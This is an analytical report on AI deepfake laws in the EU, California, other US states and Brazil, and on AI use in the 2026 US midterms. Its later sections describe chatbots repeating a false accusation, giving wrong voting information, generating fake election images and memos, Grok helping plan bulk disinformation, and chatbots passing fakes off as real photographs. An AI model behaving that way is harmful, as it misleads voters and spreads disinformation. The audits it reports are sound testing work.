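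Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Makers of generative AI must ensure that its output carries machine-readable marks. People and organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission explains that such text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Chatbots must also tell users that they are dealing with AI.

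In July, the EU adopted an amendment that postponed the marking duty until 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market before 2 August. That deadline has now passed. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists one more date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection work across companies.

From 2 December, the same amendment banned the sale of AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and of systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. These images had already harmed women in British politics, and labelling them would hardly reduce the harm.

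The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual one because it covers places and events as well as people. Under guidelines the Commission published in July, the subject only has to be something that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented missile strike counts even if everyone in it is fictitious.

The Act also has a large gap, because people acting privately do not have to label the deepfakes they post. If a student in Lyon uses a commercial generator to make a video of a minister taking a bribe and posts it as a joke, the generator's maker has to add a hidden mark, but the student does not have to label the video. A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections and public debate. It lists prominent labels as one way to do so but does not make them compulsory, so whether viewers learn that the video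 is fake depends mostly on the platform. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, think the exemption for private use could cover a large share of the people who post AI content.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it can use its measures to show regulators that they are following the law. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the law and have to justify their own methods. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the part on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include Midjourney, SpaceXAI (the owner of X) or ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden voice.

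Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, notes that the fines also apply to American companies whose output reaches people in the EU. For some systems, the Commission's AI Office can inspect a company's premises and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to cooperate or comply. The office must publish its decisions on violations and name the companies, so outsiders will be able to see how strictly it enforces the rules.

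### California's rewritten law

A California State Assembly analysis describes the state's plan as three steps: label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display both labels online. Only the first step has begun. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the version of the rules that took effect in August applied to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers had to add a hidden mark, offer users an optional visible label and provide a free detection tool.

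Less than two months later, the state replaced those rules, effective immediately. The new text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), covers every generator open to the public in California, whatever its size, but drops the optional visible label. Lawmakers warned that when visible and hidden information conflict, people lose trust in the stated origin of content and in the authenticity of the people and institutions it shows. For now, a Californian who sees an AI video may get no warning unless they check it with a tool from the generator's maker or the platform adds a label.

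That should change in 2027, when large platforms come under the law. They will have to detect standard provenance data, show it to users and stop removing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). These duties address the weakest point of signed metadata. The law will also bar websites that offer models for download from knowingly hosting ones that don't add the marks. Camera makers come under the law in 2028.

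None of this affects copies of open models that people have already downloaded. If a company learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, but it does not have to search for such cases. A notice would do little to deter an operation like CopyCop. The law also does not cover text, the main product of covert operations.

The penalty is small for a large company. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, whereas a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of up to €300 million. A court might count several violations at once, but only public lawyers, such as the attorney general, can bring a case.

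The two systems are otherwise similar. The chairs of the European working group on marking said that California's law had played an "instrumental role" in their rules (California State Senate, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). A company can therefore use the same hidden marks in both markets, which makes it more likely that people elsewhere will get them too.

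### Early evidence on compliance

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signals, and the other two, both from the video company Luma, had only a visible watermark. Most well-known generators were therefore marking their output before the December deadline. Many had started before any law required it, so the law cannot be the only reason.

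The marks often did not lead to a visible label. When the researchers uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads. The researchers also examined 400 public posts found by searching for subjects such as floods, war and Trump. They identified 43 deepfakes under the European definition, of which 14 had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share with labels could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to almost a half. Some of the posts may date from as early as 2023, so the figure describes what users saw in August 2026 rather than the effect of a law that was then a few weeks old.

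The definition was hard to apply. On some questions, the researchers initially disagreed about roughly one post in five, even though they had written detailed instructions and could take their time. A platform making the same judgement about millions of uploads will do worse, or will rely on hidden marks and miss anything that lacks them.

It is too early for evidence on the older generators, whose deadline passed days ago, or on California's platforms, whose duties have not begun. Even full compliance would have a limited effect on belief, since labels that disclosed only the use of AI lowered belief slightly in experiments.

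### American laws on election deepfakes

The United States has no federal rule specifically on AI in political advertising. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to make one, saying that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever the technology. That ban does not cover most misleading attacks. The Federal Communications Commission had proposed that year to require disclosure of AI in political advertisements on television and radio, but the proposal left out online advertisements and did not become a rule.

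State laws on election deepfakes vary. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. By the end of 2025, more than half the states had a law on election deepfakes. Most allow deepfakes that carry a disclaimer, while Texas and Minnesota prohibit them. As a result, the same advertisement can be legal in one state, illegal without a label in another and a crime in a third.

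California's laws led to the most important rulings. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a Harris campaign advertisement in which a clone of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive election content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, starting 120 days before the vote. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued at once, and X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges.

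Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He started from the rule that the First Amendment protects even deliberate falsehoods about politics, with narrow exceptions such as defamation and fraud. AB 2839 went further than defamation law because it covered content merely likely to hurt a candidate's chances. It also singled out speech by its content, so the state had to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Mendez thought that answering a fake with more speech would usually be enough, and called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law allowed parodies only if they carried a disclaimer as large as the largest text in the video, which Kohls said would have filled his screen.

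The state replied that it had a compelling interest in fair elections, that the law applied only to people who knew the content was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that corrections come too late when a fake appears just before a vote. The last point has good support. Community notes, for example, often arrive late. But the state also had to show that the danger was serious enough to justify the restriction, and the low counts of deepfakes in 2024 did not help it show this.

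AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Mendez ruled in August 2025 that it overrides AB 2655. A narrower definition of deceptive content would not remove that obstacle.

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared one of his videos. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it. She found that Kohls was not at risk of prosecution because he labelled his videos as parody and no reasonable viewer would take them for real. She also found that Franson had waited too long to claim an emergency. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional. X sued separately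 in April 2025, arguing that the threat of criminal charges would push platforms to remove lawful political speech.

One of the state's experts, the Stanford misinformation researcher Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT to help draft a statement on the dangers of deepfakes. The statement cited studies that did not exist, and Provinzino excluded it.

Narrower laws have a better chance of surviving in court. In a 2018 case, also from Minnesota, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law against false claims about when, where or how to vote would cover parts of calls like the one in New Hampshire, whether the voice came from a machine or a human impersonator. It would not cover a fake that only makes a candidate look foolish or corrupt.

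### Brazil's ban

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes the detailed rules for campaigns, organises the vote and judges disputes about it. In February 2024 it banned the use of deepfakes to harm or help a candidate, which is the kind of rule American judges would be least likely to accept. The ban covers living, dead and invented people, and applies even if the person shown has agreed. Other AI-made campaign material is legal but must carry a label. Candidates who break the ban can lose their registration or, if they have already won, their office. Platforms can share liability if they do not promptly remove prohibited content.

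The rule avoids some of the difficulties that California faced. Judges do not have to decide whether a disclaimer was large enough, and a campaign cannot defend a fake by pointing to small print. The threat of losing office should also deter a candidate more than a fine would, but it deters anonymous supporters and foreign operators much less, because they have no office to lose. The ban is so broad that it can also prohibit a harmless video in which a candidate has agreed to appear as a cartoonish version of themselves.

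The general election of October 2026 was the first presidential contest under the ban, which had already applied to the municipal elections of 2024. The number of removal orders is a poor measure of how well such a ban works, because it rises when campaigns make more deepfakes, when their rivals complain more often or when judges act faster. It also excludes fakes that nobody reported, such as voice messages in private WhatsApp groups, which are very popular in Brazil. A better test would compare how many deepfakes voters received before and after the ban, including in private messages, and allow for improvements in generators over that period.

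## Autumn 2026: the United States midterm elections

Americans voted in midterm elections on 3 November 2026, the month after Brazil held its first presidential election under its deepfake ban. In 2024 the best-known AI fake in American politics was a phone call that used a false number to hide who sent it. By 2026, candidates and political groups were openly publishing deepfakes of their opponents in advertisements. Covert operations continued, including a Russian fake that drew a large audience two weeks before the vote, but open use by campaigns had grown far faster.

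### Advertisements made with AI

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, keeps a running count of advertisements made wholly or partly with AI. It found less than $50,000 of spending on them in the 2024 cycle. Its 2026 count began in May with *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and continued in September with *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October figures. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a post-election total, taken from the journalism institute Poynter.

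| Published | Advertisements | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |
| After the vote | – | $187 million | 90% | – |

The group's spending figures are estimates by the tracking company AdImpact of what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, not what they spent on using AI. The full amount is counted whether an advertisement contains one AI-generated handshake or consists entirely of a deepfake.

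The researchers find the advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers that mention AI and looking for AI visuals in the advertising they already track. They know they miss many, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and only 30 states require one of any kind. Deepfakes are usually easy to catch. In one from the race for governor of Maine, Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. An AI-generated handshake used in place of stock footage is much harder to spot.

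Better searching probably explains part of the growth. In May the group's coders had just started checking advertisements for AI, while by September the count included advertisements that they had flagged and the team had confirmed. Better searching would also lower the share with disclaimers, since unlabelled advertisements take training to spot. But labelled advertisements were easy to find from the start, and their number rose from about 16 in May to about 59 in October. Campaigns also run more advertisements of every kind as an election approaches.

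The 2024 figure is probably too low as well. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, describes searching Meta's and Google's advertising libraries by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created", which was missing from the data that researchers could export. Still, missed advertisements can hardly account for most of a rise from under $50,000 to $187 million.

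Spending on AI advertisements remains small compared with spending on political advertising as a whole. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), the Democratic and Republican sides together spent $463 million on Senate races alone between 28 September and 11 October. That is more than three times what sponsors had spent on AI advertisements in all races during the whole cycle.

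Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that Republican sponsors accounted for 88% of the AI spending by October. Larger budgets do not explain this share, because Republicans accounted for only 58% of the Senate spending in those two weeks. Republicans told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026) that AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make, but that is equally true for Democrats. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept such advertisements because their party's leaders promote AI. This is plausible, though the count would exaggerate the difference between the parties if Democrats mostly used AI in ways that coders cannot see.

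The sponsors identified themselves but often did not disclose their use of AI. Some also dispute which advertisements need a label. *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Walker, 2026) reports that Democrats in New York asked election officials to investigate an AI advertisement by the Republican candidate for governor, which they said lacked the required label. The candidate replied that it was satire. Voters seem to want stricter limits than most states impose. In an October survey by the foundation of the political consultants' trade association, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% said the same of using an AI voice to imitate the campaign's own candidate.

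### The Texas Senate race

Both open and covert deepfakes depicted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In June, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) described an online advertisement by Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, that shows him in a dress, singing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". The advertisement drew millions of views, though few viewers can have thought that Talarico had really recorded it.

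By early September, the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, had released a more realistic advertisement. In it, an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and talks about God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, but Walker explains more exactly that the advertisement combined things Talarico had really said, changed some of the wording and left out some of the context. A video like this is awkward to rebut because Talarico could truthfully deny giving the speech but not making the remarks behind it.

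Talarico answered that he had tried to ban deepfakes by law. Texas already has a criminal ban, but it covers only the last 30 days before an election, and Paxton's advertisement came out earlier. Paxton spent almost nothing on advertising in the three weeks after Labor Day, when outside groups paid for more than four-fifths of the advertising. He had posted the video on X, and journalists then described it, so spending is a poor guide to how many people saw it.

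On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an account on X posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Independent researchers, including the social network analysis company Graphika, linked it to Storm-1516, a covert Russian network also known as CopyCop. The network had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

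On the morning of 21 October, almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results, which cited pages that did not mention the matter. Neither company responded to NewsGuard's questions.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, used to direct the federal Foreign Malign Influence Center, which the government cut back in 2025. Brandt argues that chatbots made the claim seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first point is reasonable, but there is no evidence that chatbots broadened the audience. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people asked about Talarico that morning, and those who did had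 probably heard the accusation already. For them, the chatbot failed as a fact-check but didn't start the rumour. That failure is still serious because it affects people who are cautious enough to check.

Brandt also writes that language models "absorbed" the video's claim. A day is too short to train a model on new material, so the chatbots probably found the claim through live search, in a data void. Brandt accepts that the Russians may not have been aiming at chatbots. Like Alyukov and colleagues, she wants chatbots to warn users when information is scarce. A warning would have suited the Talarico question better than blocking a list of websites, because the pages Google cited were not spreading the claim.

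### How chatbots answered questions about voting

In a larger test, run from February to August 2026, the Brennan Center put false claims about elections to six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. The testers posed as people who sympathised with the claims, using material from the social media feeds of real election deniers. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that no chatbot endorsed a conspiracy theory, even after repeated questioning.

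The age of the claims probably explains the difference from the Talarico case. Officials and journalists have written about claims of rigged voting machines and non-citizen voting for years, while the accusation against Talarico was a day old. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix that new rumours about voting tend to repeat familiar themes, which chatbots can already rebut. That is a good reason for optimism about claims of stuffed ballot boxes, but not about an invented scandal involving a candidate.

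The chatbots were less reliable on details. Half of the answers contained a factual error or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had a broken link or a misleading citation, so about one in six had both. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that bribing a single election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to federal web pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Norden worries that small mistakes will give people who believe a conspiracy theory a reason to dismiss the whole answer.

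Errors matter more when someone is asking how to vote. In June, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue report *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They asked each model 15 practical questions about voting and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They repeated the questions for ten states in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Like the Brennan Center, they found that the models usually rejected the false claims. In English, no model affirmed them more than 4% of the time.

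On the practical questions in English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. About 12% were outdated or wrong and could have badly misled a voter. Meta's model twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. In Spanish, only 55% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong.

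OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini with 84%. The other four scored between 61% and 66%. The order of those four means little, because the highest and lowest are only about seven answers apart out of 150, and the researchers asked each question just once.

In a separate audit of chatbots and AI summaries, Kevin Greene of Princeton University found higher accuracy, between about 92% and 95% (described in Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). Much of the gap comes from scoring, since the Institute's figure rises from 71% to about 88% if correct but incomplete answers count as accurate. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, where models are more likely to be out of date. They tested five of the six models through developer connections, which may lack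 the election safeguards of the public apps. Both audits found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English.

Few people knowingly relied on these answers. The Pew Research Center found in October that 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question and 12% had received an outdated or wrong answer, about one adult in 100 would have been misled. The real number could be lower, because most people ask easier questions than the Institute did, or higher, because many ask more than one. Pew's figure leaves out people who read AI summaries without seeking them. About 60% of Americans say they read such summaries in search results, though not necessarily about elections.

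### The companies' safeguards

Google and Microsoft both announced safeguards for the midterms in September. Microsoft admitted that election information is difficult for AI because it changes quickly and may be incomplete or disputed. About a month later, both companies' chatbots repeated the accusation against Talarico. Newton (2026) reports in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that by election day several leading AI companies had also set up "war rooms" to deal with problems as they arose.

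The Brennan Center's tests provide some independent evidence on safeguards for images. In the main study, every tool produced convincing false material, including a picture of someone stuffing a drop box with ballots, a forged government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and a picture of an invented raid on people registering voters. Some chatbots refused to help plan such material in bulk, but Grok did not. Grok's published instructions listed forbidden activities but did not include election disinformation.

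When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, they found that some safeguards had improved and others had weakened. ChatGPT had sometimes made realistic fakes in response to requests about election fraud, but now it consistently produced cartoons. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

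OpenAI's solution is sensible because satirists and teachers can still use a cartoon, but nobody will mistake it for a photograph of a crime. The solution limits users only slightly, and other companies could copy it. It would not have stopped the Talarico video, whose makers could have used any generator.

Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise AI-generated images, including ones they had made themselves. Norden told Hendrix that they sometimes described a fake as a picture of a real event and credited a photographer. California's transparency law, which took effect in August, requires companies to offer a detection tool, but a follow-up test after that had similar results. Companies had evidently not built such a tool into the chatbots people already use. Someone who checked a fake picture of ballot fraud with a chatbot could therefore have become more convinced that it was real.

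These tests show which requests can succeed, but not how often people made them or how widely the resulting pictures spread. Outsiders would need the companies' records of refused and completed requests, and the platforms' data on which pictures circulated, to judge whether the safeguards worked.

Election officials had little contact with the companies that might have helped them correct wrong answers. Bode and Groome report that, at a meeting shortly before the vote, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology described a sizable communication gap between the two groups. Federal agencies could no longer easily fill that gap. Norden said that many officials would now refuse federal help even if Congress paid for it, because they no longer trust the government and the people they used to work with have left.

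### Whether the advertisements changed votes

A week before the election, Newton's newsletter Platformer ran the headline "The AI election that wasn't" and attributed this to voters having other things on their minds. Some campaign operatives had also expected AI advertisements to achieve little. They told Axios in April that most voters could tell what was real and that campaigns risked a backlash if they tried to mislead them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton would have done better to present Talarico's real quotations without embellishment.

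A fake may still influence people who recognise it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that people who see a video of a public figure doing something bad may feel worse about that person even if they know the video is synthetic. Ridout likewise thinks that voters may be influenced by false claims in advertisements they recognise as AI-generated, or may give up on knowing what to believe. People can also disapprove of an advertisement and still think less of its target, so the survey in which 95% of voters objected to deceptive deepfakes does not establish whether deepfakes sway voters.

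The election results also cannot show whether AI advertisements worked, even where the candidates who used them won. If a candidate who used them lost by four points, the advertisements might have had no effect, or they might have narrowed a six-point defeat to four. Candidates who are behind may also be more willing to risk a controversial technique, which would make it look less effective than it is. And because about nine in ten of the AI advertisements came from the Republican side, how effective they appeared would depend heavily on how Republicans did nationally.

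A better test would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the AI. Researchers could randomly assign voters to see no advertisement, Talarico's real remarks as text on the screen, or an AI-generated Talarico delivering the same remarks. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the remarks, and comparing the last two would measure what the deepfake added. Surveying the same people again on election day would show whether any effect had lasted.

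Such an experiment would have to be very large to detect effects that matter in a close race. In an evenly divided electorate, a simple comparison would need roughly 157,000 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in a candidate's support. Researchers would need fewer if they knew beforehand how each person intended to vote. A campaign or a group of broadcasters could also show an advertisement in randomly chosen areas and compare the official results there with those elsewhere, which would avoid relying on survey answers. That would require many areas and a campaign willing not to show the advertisement to some of its voters.
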